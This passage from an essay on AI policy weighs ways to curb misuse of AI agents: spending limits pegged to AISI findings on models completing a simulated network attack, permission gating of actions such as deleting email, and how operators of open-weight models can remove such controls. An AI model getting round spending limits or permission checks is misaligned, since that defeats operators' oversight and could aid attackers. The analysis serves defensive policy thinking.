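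Spending limits cover parallel work better. In AISI's tests, no model completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, which would cost about $25 at the rate AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. A provider could set a limit below that for new customers and raise it after checking who they are. This would inconvenience some legitimate programmers, and the limit would have to fall as models needed fewer tokens for the attack. But it would slow an anonymous attacker far more than a moderate rise in the price of memory would.

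Permissions are the most precise option because they can block a dangerous action without affecting the rest of the agent's work. An agent that can't delete email without approval is safer however much memory it has. But permissions depend on correct software, as the configuration error behind Anthropic's four security incidents showed.

All these direct limits require an operator willing to apply them. Someone running an open-weight model at home can remove them, and a company may loosen them to attract customers. A government could require providers to keep them but couldn't easily enforce that on private machines. Expensive memory makes the most difference on those same machines, although it raises costs for everyone else as well.
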